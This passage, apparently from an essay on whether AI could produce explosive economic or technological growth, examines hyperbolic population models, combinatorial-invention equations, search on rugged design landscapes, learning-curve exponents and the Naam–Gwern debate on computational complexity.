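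|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, so population dropped below the forecast at about that time.

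The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the equation implied only 1.7%. By 2019 the equation implied 13%, but the UN put actual growth at about 1%. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the UN now expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and end the century at about 10.2 billion. The equation predicted that population would pass 10.3 billion around the start of 2009.

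The loop broke because more output stopped leading to more people. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had raised population by keeping more children alive. As child deaths fell, parents began having fewer children, especially once contraception and city life spread, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The birth rate is now a little under half its 1960 level.

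Human biology would have stopped the feedback loop soon afterwards anyway. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. From 2007 onwards, the 1960 equation required the population to double in less than ten years. This is the minimum generation time discussed in the previous section, which for humans is set mainly by the length of childhood.

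Johansen and Sornette anticipated the objection that growth was already slowing. They argued that real systems never reach a singularity because friction and limited size round off the curve first. Growth had peaked about 80 years before their predicted date, which is only 4% of the period they studied, so they took the slowdown as a sign that a change of regime had begun. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory hard to test, because the population record can no longer refute it if acceleration and slowdown both count as support.

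Output has not followed its curve either, though the gap is smaller. A curve with Roodman's exponent and a singular date of 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Putting 3.7% into the formula for t* moves the singular date to about 2069. Output would then take 36 years to grow tenfold and only 10 more to grow tenfold again. Taken at face value, the historical exponent implies decades of fairly ordinary growth before anything sudden.

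### How good is the evidence for a hyperbola?

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the data cannot support the claim. Much of the ancient data is guesswork, sometimes based on the guesser's own model of how populations grow. The apparent speed-up after the year 1 would disappear if the population estimate for that year were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Published figures support his claim. Roodman puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and Johansen and Sornette put it at 600 million around 1600. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated 231 million for the year 1, which implies that the doubling time fell from about 1,700 years before that date to about 1,200 years after it. Johansen and Sornette's estimate for the year 1 is about 300 million, which implies a doubling time of about 1,600 years in both periods. Whether growth accelerated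 at all over these nearly 12,000 years therefore depends on which estimate for the year 1 is used, and the two differ by only 30%.

Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so estimates of earlier output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant and do not provide a second, independent test. Extra data points filled in from a smooth curve do not help much either, and Johansen and Sornette concede that population figures for past centuries all come from some sort of statistical model.

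The usual graph also makes the fit look better than it is. It plots output against the time left until the singular date, with both on logarithmic scales, which compresses thousands of years into a short stretch of the axis. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the singular date for population, and all three fit the acceleration. A few separate growth spurts, such as those that came with farming and industry, could produce a similar line.

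Roodman tested his own model by fitting it to data up to 1700 and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, while the four data points since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Random shocks around one steady law should not produce such runs of high and low results. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, which gives some support to Hanson's view.

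Roodman agrees that the data are bad, but in the discussion of Garfinkel's review he objects to comparing curves by eye, because a proposed shape for history will fit any data unless it specifies how large and how lasting the deviations from it can be. A theory that growth came in separate spurts therefore needs a statistical model too.

His other defence is that in standard growth models, growth normally accelerates or collapses if people, capital and technology all grow through reinvested output. Growth is steady only when economists assume that some of these inputs grow at a fixed rate. Even so, acceleration need not mean a singularity. Roodman notes that a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also promote each other's growth, grows ever faster but stays finite at every date, like the A log A curve in the previous section. When Roodman added natural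 resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### Would AI repair the loop?

Alexander (2019) says in *1960* that the singularity was "cancelled" that year, and argues that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives the argument in economic terms. For 10,000 years labour, capital and technology could all accumulate as output grew, and growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more labour, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. If investment can buy AI workers, labour can again accumulate as output grows.

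The break in the loop is the best-documented part of this history, because modern population figures are good. They show that acceleration stopped once families stopped having more children as they grew richer. The earlier acceleration is less certain, but growth did speed up over the longest span, since no economy of 10,000 BCE could have doubled in 19 years. Whether it followed a hyperbola or a few jumps matters less here, because growth became much faster either way. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes a similar point, that if history is a series of growth modes, one can still ask whether a faster one could follow.

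The assumption that more people produce more ideas fits recent history less well. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If population growth alone set the pace of invention, growth in output per person should have slowed. Other factors, such as a larger share of people working in research or ideas arriving from abroad, may have compensated, but in that case the number of people is a poor measure of research effort, and the number of AI workers might be no better.

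History provides no evidence for the new link, from money to AI workers. Before the demographic transition, extra output fed children who grew up to do every kind of work, including whatever research there was. Extra output spent on chips adds workers this versatile only if AI can do nearly all the tasks in research and production. If people still have to do some of those tasks, the number of people available will not grow with investment, and the feedback loop will be only partly restored. History also doesn't show how long each cycle of the new loop would take. A child needs about two decades to become a worker. A company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a free chip, but if it needs more chips, it may have to wait years for a new factory to be built.

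## Inventions as combinations of earlier inventions

In Kremer's model, the exponent of 2 comes from larger populations having more ideas. The same exponent can also arise if each new invention combines older ones. The economist Brian Arthur suggested that technology mostly advances this way, and that this is why it has sped up.

A stock of N inventions contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large. Ten inventions make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If every pair has the same small chance of producing something new each year, then

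dN/dt = μN²

where the constant μ absorbs the factor of one half. This is the growth equation with r = 2, and N reaches infinity after 1/(μN₀) years, where N₀ is the starting stock. A stock that starts out growing by 2% a year gets there in 50 years.

### How many inventions combine, and how fast they age

The equation assumes that each new invention combines two earlier ones, and that an invention's age doesn't affect how useful it is as an ingredient. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, each new invention combines k earlier ones, and an invention becomes less likely to be used as it ages. An invention's age, a, is the number of inventions that have appeared since it did.

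Suppose first that relevance falls as a power law, a^(−γ). With γ = 0.5, an invention with 100 successors is a tenth as relevant as an invention with one. Adding up the relevance of all N inventions gives an effective pool of N^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Since each new invention draws on this pool k times,

dN/dt = constant × N^(k(1−γ))

The growth exponent is therefore r = k(1−γ), and a singularity requires k to be greater than 1/(1−γ).

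| Ageing exponent γ | r if two combine | r if three combine | A singularity needs k above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ageing) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |

At γ = 0.5, pairs give only exponential growth, so more than two inventions must combine to produce a singularity.

If relevance falls exponentially, as e^(−γa), the effective pool never exceeds 1/γ, however many inventions accumulate. Growth starts out hyperbolic, while hardly anything is obsolete, and ends linear, with the same number of new inventions every year. In one example, Solé and colleagues start with 5,000 inventions and set γ so that the effective pool can never exceed 500,000. Extrapolating the early hyperbolic growth gives infinitely many inventions in year 250, while the full equation gives about 144,000. The growth rate keeps rising for another 12 years, peaks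 at about 16% a year and then falls. An observer in year 250 would therefore see growth accelerating, with no sign of the coming slowdown.

This result depends on counting age in inventions. If age is instead counted in years, and inventions stay useful for τ years on average, the effective pool E follows dE/dt = μE² − E/τ when pairs combine. If E starts above 1/(μτ), new inventions appear faster than old ones become obsolete, and the singularity returns. Counting in inventions is probably more realistic, since the harness became obsolete because of the car rather than its age in years. But some knowledge does fade with time, for example when the people who understood it retire.

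### The fit to US patents

Solé and colleagues compared their model with the running total of US patents from 1835 to 2010. They plotted new patents per year against that total and found three periods with different exponents.

| Period | Exponent r | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1 | exponential |
| From then until about 1990 | 0.5 | slower than exponential |
| 1990–2010 | 2 in the text, 3/2 in a figure caption | hyperbolic |

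The mismatch in the last row shifts the singular date by about 20 years if the total was growing by 5% a year in 2010. The date is around 2030 with an exponent of 2 and around 2050 with an exponent of 1.5.

They estimated the date by trying successive years and keeping the one that fitted best, which was 2027, with r at about 2.14. According to the text, this fit uses the data from 1980 onwards, but another caption gives the start as 1950. They admit that choosing which period to use is far from simple, because changes in Patent Office policy also affected the numbers.

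The model could explain the three periods by changes in how inventions age. If inventions combine in pairs, γ would have to be 0.5 in the first period, 0.75 in the second and 0 in the third. But nobody measured γ separately, and it is hard to see why inventions should have stopped ageing around 1990.

The fitted curve does not match growth since 2010. On the curve, the total grows by 5% a year in 2010, 12% in 2020 and 87% at the start of 2026, when it is almost 12 times its 2010 level. To match this, the Patent Office would have had to grant over ten times as many patents in 16 years as in its entire previous history, but it granted far fewer. Bellina and colleagues, who had data up to 2020, describe growth since 1900 as exponential. They see no singularity in the record, though a fit over 120 years might not show a mild upturn at the end.

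The journal version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), omits the fit, the three periods and the 2027 date. It states that the model isn't meant to reproduce the patent series. The condition on k and γ remains, which is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on the patents.

### The adjacent possible

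The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman goes further than pairs. He calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". What exists limits what can come next, so nobody could have built the Space Shuttle before the development of rockets. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how it fills up (TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible). Leaving out items that disappear, the formula is

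M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ × (number of ways to choose i items from M(t))

where M(t) is the number of items at step t, αᵢ is the share of combinations of i items that succeed, and the sum runs from i = 2 up to all M(t) items at once. If the same share α succeeds at every size, the sum is α × (2^M − M − 1).

The run below starts with ten items, and one combination in 10,000 succeeds at each step. The equation allows fractions of an item.

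| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 14.6 |
| 16 | 17.0 |
| 17 | 30.5 |
| 18 | about 150,000 |
| 19 | a number with about 45,000 digits |

Almost nothing happens for the first 15 steps. Growth then explodes because each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next item takes at most half as long to arrive. The first extra item takes about 10 steps at the starting pace, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20.

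Losses rarely change this pattern. In another run by Cortês and colleagues, starting with two items and a success share of 1%, the explosion comes after 85 steps without losses. Losing exactly 0.5% of the items at each step would hold the number constant. A loss of 0.4999% only delays the explosion to step 686, while a loss of 1% eliminates all the items. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) add chance in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* and prove that their random version always ends in either explosion or extinction. Of ten simulations with a 1% loss, seven exploded and three died out. Without losses, they calculate that the explosion takes 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and their simulations took about 250 steps on average.

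The number of items reaches infinity at a finite date in the continuous-time model of Steel and colleagues, but never in the version with fixed-length time steps. The difference matters little in practice, because no count of real things could match the table past step 18.

The variant most relevant to AI also lets single items improve without combining. Cortês and colleagues set this improvement at 1% per step and make successful combinations very rare. The number of items then grows exponentially for about 210 steps, after which combinations become the main source of growth and the number explodes. Cortês and colleagues stress that the earlier growth is so exactly exponential that it gives essentially no warning of the explosion.

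Someone who recorded where each new item came from, rather than only the total, would have had some warning of the explosion. In their example, combinations account for about 3% of the growth at 12 items, 10% at 14 and over 40% at 17, where the explosion begins. The climb from 12 to 17 takes roughly 30 steps.

The equation's fit to history is less clear. Steel and colleagues point to the number of human tools, which grew from perhaps a dozen simple stone ones to billions, and to world output, which stayed nearly flat for centuries and then rose steeply. They concede that outside changes, such as mass production and international trade, could produce the same curve. Many equations have a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so the shape alone is weak evidence for this one.

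### From the Milky Way to the internet

Bellina and colleagues apply the TAP equation to macroevolution, meaning the largest changes in the history of life and civilisation. They use two published lists of turning points. One has 27 events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and the other has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

In their fit to the longer list, each gap between events is about 60% as long as the one before, which puts the singularity at 2058, give or take 18 years. The shorter list puts it at 2016, give or take three years, a date that had already passed when they did the work. They attribute this to the choice of end point, and note that Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. The lists are a bigger weakness, since historians remember recent events in more detail and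 may list more of them for that reason.

To show that real events can continue past a singular date, they step forward from one event to the next. This puts the next two events at about 2045 and 2065, the second after the singularity. But each gap is still about two thirds of the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many events would occur before about 2103, so treating events as separate steps doesn't by itself rule out a singularity.

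### Someone has to test the combinations

A combination is useless until somebody has tried it, and there are soon too many combinations for anyone to try them all. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs but about 10^30 combinations of all sizes. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, models new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the plant varieties that an agricultural research station breeds. He concludes that potential ideas are plentiful and that our ability to turn them into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Jones, whose research equation appeared in the first section, similarly treats research as evaluating recipes. N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, far more than anyone could evaluate when N is large.

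If testing is the limit, the growth equation changes. Let T be the number of combinations that inventors test each year and p the share that work:

dN/dt = p × T

The growth rate no longer depends on the number of possible combinations. If T and p are fixed, N grows linearly. If T rises in proportion to N, N grows exponentially. A singularity requires T to rise faster than that, or p to keep rising.

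*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this matters. Its model also starts from the adjacent possible but produces no explosion. An urn holds balls of different colours. At each step someone draws one ball and returns it with extra copies, and if its colour has never been drawn before, they also add balls of several new colours. The possibilities keep expanding, but with one draw per step, the number of colours seen can grow at most linearly. If the copies outnumber the new colours, growth is slower than linear.

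Tria and colleagues found this slower growth in the words of texts, the songs people play online, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people attach to web content. In all four, the number of distinct items rises as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) gives exponents of 0.45 for books and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. Ten times as many words therefore include about 2.8 times as many distinct words, and ten times as many tags include about six times as many distinct tags. None of these data cover technology, and hearing a song for the first time is much easier than inventing something. The exponents also describe how novelty grows with the number of actions rather than with time, so novelty per year can still rise if people do more each year.

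Patents provide more direct evidence. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) treated each code as a component and each set of codes on a patent as a combination, using patents from 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. The introduction of new codes then slowed sharply, while the number of new combinations kept pace with the number of patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used.

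If a shortage of components had held invention back, new combinations should have slowed along with new codes. They didn't, and inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations that the codes allow. This fits Weitzman's view that testing is the limit, but it doesn't show what set the pace of testing. The number of inventors and their funding are obvious candidates. The codes are also an imperfect measure of components, since patent examiners decide when an invention needs a new code.

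Bellina and colleagues explain the same record without mentioning testing. They treat patents as combinations of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, and the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes, so patents grew exponentially over time. There is no singularity because patents rarely add to the stock of components. Their fit implies that by 2020 there was one new code for every 821 patents. On this account, AI would have to discover new components to cause an explosion, not just find new uses for old ones.

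Youn and colleagues found that 89% of the codes appeared on patents filed since 2000, and that 99% had never gone unused for more than seven years. So old technologies rarely stop being useful in new inventions. Although individual patents are cited less as they age, each code covers a broad capability, such as measuring things with superconductors above a certain temperature, that can stay in use after every device that first used it has been abandoned.

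### If AI makes testing cheap

If AI allowed a thousand times as many tests with the same resources, an inventor trying every pair of components could cover about 32 times as many components. An inventor trying combinations of every size could cover only ten more components, because each one doubles the number of combinations and 2^10 is about a thousand. Exhaustive search therefore gains little from the extra tests, and AI would help more by predicting which combinations are worth testing.

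Even a thousandfold rise in testing speeds up growth only once. For growth to keep accelerating, new inventions must increase the capacity to test. More efficient AI software can do this by letting the same chips run more experiments. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly p falls as researchers use up the good combinations, so the outcome again depends on how λ compares with β.

Some tests need only a computer. A program can check a mathematical proof or measure the speed of a new sorting algorithm in seconds. Testing a new method of training AI also needs only computers, but it requires training a model. Because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, at least some of these tests must run at full scale, which takes months and a large share of a company's chips.

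Other tests have to happen in the physical world. Someone has to make a new transistor material before anyone can measure it, and a new step in chip production has to run many times before its failure rate is clear. A drug trial lasts at least as long as the drug takes to work. Simulations can replace some of these experiments, but they are least reliable for materials and conditions unlike any already measured.

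AI could still speed up this kind of research a great deal. If a laboratory can do 100 experiments a year and one candidate in a thousand works, choosing at random would produce one success every ten years. If AI picked candidates well enough that one in ten worked, the laboratory would have ten successes a year, a hundred times as many. But even with perfect predictions, it could have no more than 100 a year, and any further gain would require more laboratories or faster experiments.

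## Why complex designs improve more slowly

The share of tests that succeed usually falls as a technology gets better. A random change has a fair chance of improving a bad design but nearly always makes an excellent one worse. Models of search describe how quickly the chance of improvement falls, and some explain that rate by how strongly the parts of a design depend on one another.

### Search on a rugged landscape

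In Kauffman's NK model, a design is a list of N parts, each of which can take one of two forms. Each part contributes a random amount to performance, and that amount depends on the part's own form and the forms of K other parts. The possible designs make up a landscape in which height is performance and designs that differ in one part are neighbours. A designer who changes one part at a time and keeps only the improvements climbs until no single change helps.

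If K is 0, the parts are independent, and the designer always reaches the only peak by choosing the best form of each part. As K rises, a change that improves one part may make others worse, and the landscape has many peaks. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) gives an example with N = 16 and K = 5. Of the 65,536 possible designs, 296 are peaks, and a designer who accepts only improvements can get stuck on any of the 295 lower ones.

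At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing one part changes every contribution, so a design's performance doesn't help predict its neighbours' performance. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) works out this case. A design outperforms all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N+1), so there are about 3,900 such peaks when N = 16. Each improvement also halves, on average, the number of neighbours that are better still. A search with 1,000 neighbours at each step therefore gets stuck after about ten improvements, even if it starts from the worst design.

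Kauffman and Levin compared this prediction with the immune system, where about 1,000 single mutations are possible in the gene region that shapes part of an antibody. Antibodies typically pick up six to eight mutations as they adapt to an infection, which is close to the predicted number. But biologists rarely observe the intermediate steps, so the match is only suggestive.

A designer who changes many parts at once can't get stuck, because every design is within reach. But each improvement doubles the expected number of trials needed to find the next. The designer therefore finds about log₂ G improvements in G trials, which is 10 in a thousand trials and 20 in a million. Kauffman and Levin tested this on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities, the number of improvements rose with the logarithm of the number of trials,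 at about 80% of the predicted rate.

Most real designs lie between these extremes, because similar designs tend to perform similarly. In Kauffman and Levin's simulations, changing one element at a time brought quick gains for about 60 steps and then almost none. Changing two or three at a time kept producing gains for longer. Larger jumps did worse, because they undid what already worked in the design. *Landscapes* (Lobo and Macready, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion about firms. A firm with poor or average technology should try technologies very different from its own, then more similar ones once it has found some improvements.

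For a designer making large random jumps, the wait between improvements would shrink only if each improvement more than doubled the speed of later trials.

### How interdependence sets the learning exponent

Counting improvements leaves out their size. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, include it by giving each of a technology's n components a cost. The technology's total cost is the sum of these costs, and each attempt to reduce it has four steps:

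1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components whose costs depend on it. There are d of them, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of the d components.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Consider a single component whose new costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If its present cost is c, a new draw is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper draw halves the cost on average. The average change per attempt is therefore

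dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

Cost falls as 1/t, where t is the number of attempts, because each success halves both the cost and the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

If d components change together, their new costs have to be low at the same time, and the chance of this shrinks much faster as costs fall. The general result is

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

so the learning exponent is w = 1/(γd). The constant γ describes how rare cheap versions of a single component are. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely, and a higher value makes very cheap versions rarer. With γ = 1, a tenfold fall in cost takes 10 times as many attempts if components are independent, 100 times as many if they change in pairs, and 1,000 times as many if they change in threes.

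McNerney and colleagues checked the formula by simulating designs with 10 or 30 components and with d equal to 1 or 4. After an initial flat stretch, costs fell at the predicted rate. More components made the flat stretch longer but did not change the exponent. In this model, a design with thousands of parts can improve as fast in the long run as one with ten, provided its parts are no more interdependent.

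In real designs, some components are connected to more components than others. An engineer can make a component cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. How fast it gets cheaper depends on the easiest route, which is the one that requires changing the fewest components together. The whole technology improves only as fast as its slowest component. McNerney and colleagues call the number of components that must change together on that component's easiest route the design complexity, d*, which replaces d in the formula.

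"Role of design complexity in technology improvement" reports 50,000 simulations for each of three designs with seven components. In one design, four components were equally hard to improve, with d* = 2, and total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, the hardest component had a value of 4 and the next hardest had a value of 2. The hardest component came to account for most of the cost, so total cost changed little for long periods and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. A technology can therefore advance suddenly even while its average progress is slowing down.

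The model simplifies one from *The production recipes approach to modeling technological innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000), which treated a production process as a recipe with interacting steps. Simulated costs appeared to follow a power law under some conditions, but this earlier model was too complicated for anyone to derive the exponent.

The simpler model's largest weakness when applied to AI is that its attempts are random and have no memory. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. How much better depends on what the intelligence changes. If AI picks candidates that succeed ten times as often at every level of cost, progress is ten times faster but the exponent stays the same. If AI redesigns the technology so that fewer components depend on one another, the exponent rises. For example, if d* fell from 3 to 2, a tenfold gain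 would take 100 times as many attempts instead of 1,000 times as many.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery might make possible designs with costs outside the original range. The formula also lacks a direct test. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing it by comparing each technology's cost history with engineers' charts of which components affect which, but γ is hard to measure separately.

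### Measured learning curves

Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane fell as a power of the number made. Many other products have followed a similar curve, now known as Wright's law:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

McNerney and colleagues give 20% as a typical reported fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. The exponent is then w = −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32, which their model would give if γd were about 3. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes 10^(1/0.32), or about 1,300, times the cumulative production, so a firm that had made 1,000 units would have to bring its total to about 1.3 million.

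Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, however much is produced. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared its forecasts with those of Wright's law in 2013. In their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law comes first and Moore's law is not far behind. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, quoted in the same paper, applied Moore's law to 53 technologies in 2016. They treated it as a trend with random shocks that do not fade, so forecasts become less certain further into the future. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

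One reason for the near tie is that both laws can be true at once, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes. If cumulative production grows by 20% a year and w is 0.32, cost falls by about 5.7% every year under Wright's law, and a version of Moore's law would give the same yearly fall.

The laws give different predictions for what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the effort. Costs would fall faster under Wright's law, but extra effort would make no difference if improvement depended only on time. Effort probably matters to some extent, since a technology that nobody works on is unlikely to improve. But some of the improvement may come from slow processes, such as advances in neighbouring industries, and we can't separate their effect from that of effort using records in which effort and time rise steadily together.

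### When a learning curve accelerates

None of these studies of learning curves considers AI that supplies its own research effort, but the condition for acceleration takes only a short calculation. Let x be cumulative effort, and let productivity be x^w. If AI does all the work, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to productivity:

dx/dt = k × x^w

This is the growth equation with w as its exponent. Growth accelerates only if w is above 1, so each doubling of effort must cut costs by more than 50%. Rewriting the equation for productivity gives a growth exponent of

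r = 2 − 1/w

which is above 1 under the same condition.

| Cost fall per doubling of effort | w | Effort needed for a tenfold gain | r | Time for each doubling of productivity, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.8 million times | −4.6 | 48 times as long |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1,300 times | −1.1 | 4.3 times as long |
| 30% | 0.51 | 88 times | 0.06 | 1.9 times as long |
| 50% | 1 | 10 times | 1 | the same |
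| 60% | 1.32 | 5.7 times | 1.24 | 0.84 times as long |
| 75% | 2 | 3.2 times | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long |

In the typical case of a 20% fall, each doubling of productivity takes 8.6 times as much effort as the one before. AI that has become twice as productive supplies effort only twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 4.3 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take more than four years and the third more than 18.

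If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1 in Jones's equation), the learning exponent w equals the returns to research, λ/β. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, the difficulty exponent β is then γ × d*. This gives one possible reason why ideas get harder to find: as a design improves, a further gain requires several interdependent parts to turn out well together.

The measured exponents describe how technologies improve with production, but a takeoff depends on research. Workers learn to build aeroplanes faster by building them, while engineers may develop a better aeroplane without building many. An AI company can serve a trained model to a million more customers without learning anything about how to train the next one. McNerney and colleagues mention investment, research spending and time as alternatives to production, and say the choice among them is seriously debated.

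Measuring w against research instead of production can move it across the threshold. Suppose cumulative production doubles ten times while cumulative research doubles only three times. If w is 0.32 for production, productivity doubles 3.2 times. Measuring the same gains against research gives w = 1.07, just enough for acceleration. If research had doubled 20 times instead, w would be 0.16. If some of the gains came from experience in the factory, neither 1.07 nor 0.16 would be the true effect of research.

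### Research productivity and progress in AI algorithms

Other economists have measured research effort directly. The best-known study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), covers industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it shows that these industries need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. In Jones's equation, this means β is well above zero.

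Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion unless β is also above λ. Suppose chip performance doubles ten times while the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace doubles twice. Each researcher then contributes a quarter as much to the growth rate as before. But each doubling of research labour still comes with five doublings of performance, so λ/β is 5. If AI did all the research and each doubling of performance doubled the AI workforce, progress would accelerate strongly.

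Cunningham and colleagues split the growth exponent into the direct effect of existing technology on further progress, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation, and an indirect effect through more capable AI. They report that historical estimates put the direct effect below 1 for software and AI algorithms, as they do for older industries, so accumulated knowledge alone has not been enough to make algorithmic progress accelerate.

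Algorithmic progress in AI has still been very fast. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut this requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

A typical factory exponent can't account for this. With w = 0.32, a 700-fold gain would take about 700 million times the cumulative effort, and AI research grew far less than that in seven years. For w to be above 1, cumulative research effort must have grown less than 700-fold. Whether it did depends on how one counts effort, because AI companies were adding both people and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithmic progress relied on this growth in computing power. Counting only people would therefore attribute to them gains that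 came partly from running more and larger experiments.

Estimates of the rate can depend on which ability is measured, since a method that makes a model better at predicting text may do less for its ability to write software. They can also depend on the size of the model. If a new method halves the computing needed for a small model and cuts it tenfold for a large one, researchers studying small models would measure one doubling of efficiency, while those studying large models would measure more than three. Outsiders also can't see most of what AI companies discover. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the most important unknowns, and ask the companies to publish it.

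### The argument from computational complexity

Every known exact method for finding the highest peak of a rugged NK landscape takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has argued that problems like this make a sudden takeoff very unlikely. The writer Gwern quotes his argument at length and replies to it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam's example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still difficult. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a problem twice the size. Naam argues that if designing minds is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

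Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. Naam's follow-up post starts from a more useful assumption, that a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, and assumes that the difficulty of creating a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If every generation has the same computing time to design the next, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. This matches Naam's conclusion that improvement levels off when difficulty grows faster than intelligence.

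The ceiling depends on the assumption that the amount of computing is fixed, which Gwern considers the weakest assumption. If computing time doubles with each generation, the levels of intelligence become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could get the same result by spending twice as long on each generation as on the last. Its intelligence would then rise linearly over time, with no ceiling. Quadratic difficulty is equivalent to a learning exponent of 0.5, so it rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows AI to become far more capable than people. Naam's assumption of quadratic difficulty rests only on an analogy with chemistry, and a slower rise in difficulty would change the result.

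Gwern also argues that AI rarely needs exact solutions. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route, although the largest such problem that Gwern reports as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two programs whose workload grows at the same rate may differ in speed by several orders of magnitude because one has better code or specialised chips.

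These points argue convincingly against the idea that hard problems keep AI close to the human level, but they give less support to a fast takeoff. An approximation saves effort by leaving out the part of the search that takes the most computing, and as Gwern acknowledges, the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount. If later gains in AI depend on that last fraction, they will come slowly.

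Gwern also replies that a small advantage can be decisive. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, while the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, is about 2882. The ratings imply that Komodo would score 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also add up, as when an investor earns slightly more than others every year. So AI could have large effects even if its abilities improved slowly, but an advantage can take a long time to build. About four decades passed between the first programs that could play a full game of chess and the first match in which a program beat a reigning world champion.

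## How the slowest task limits the whole

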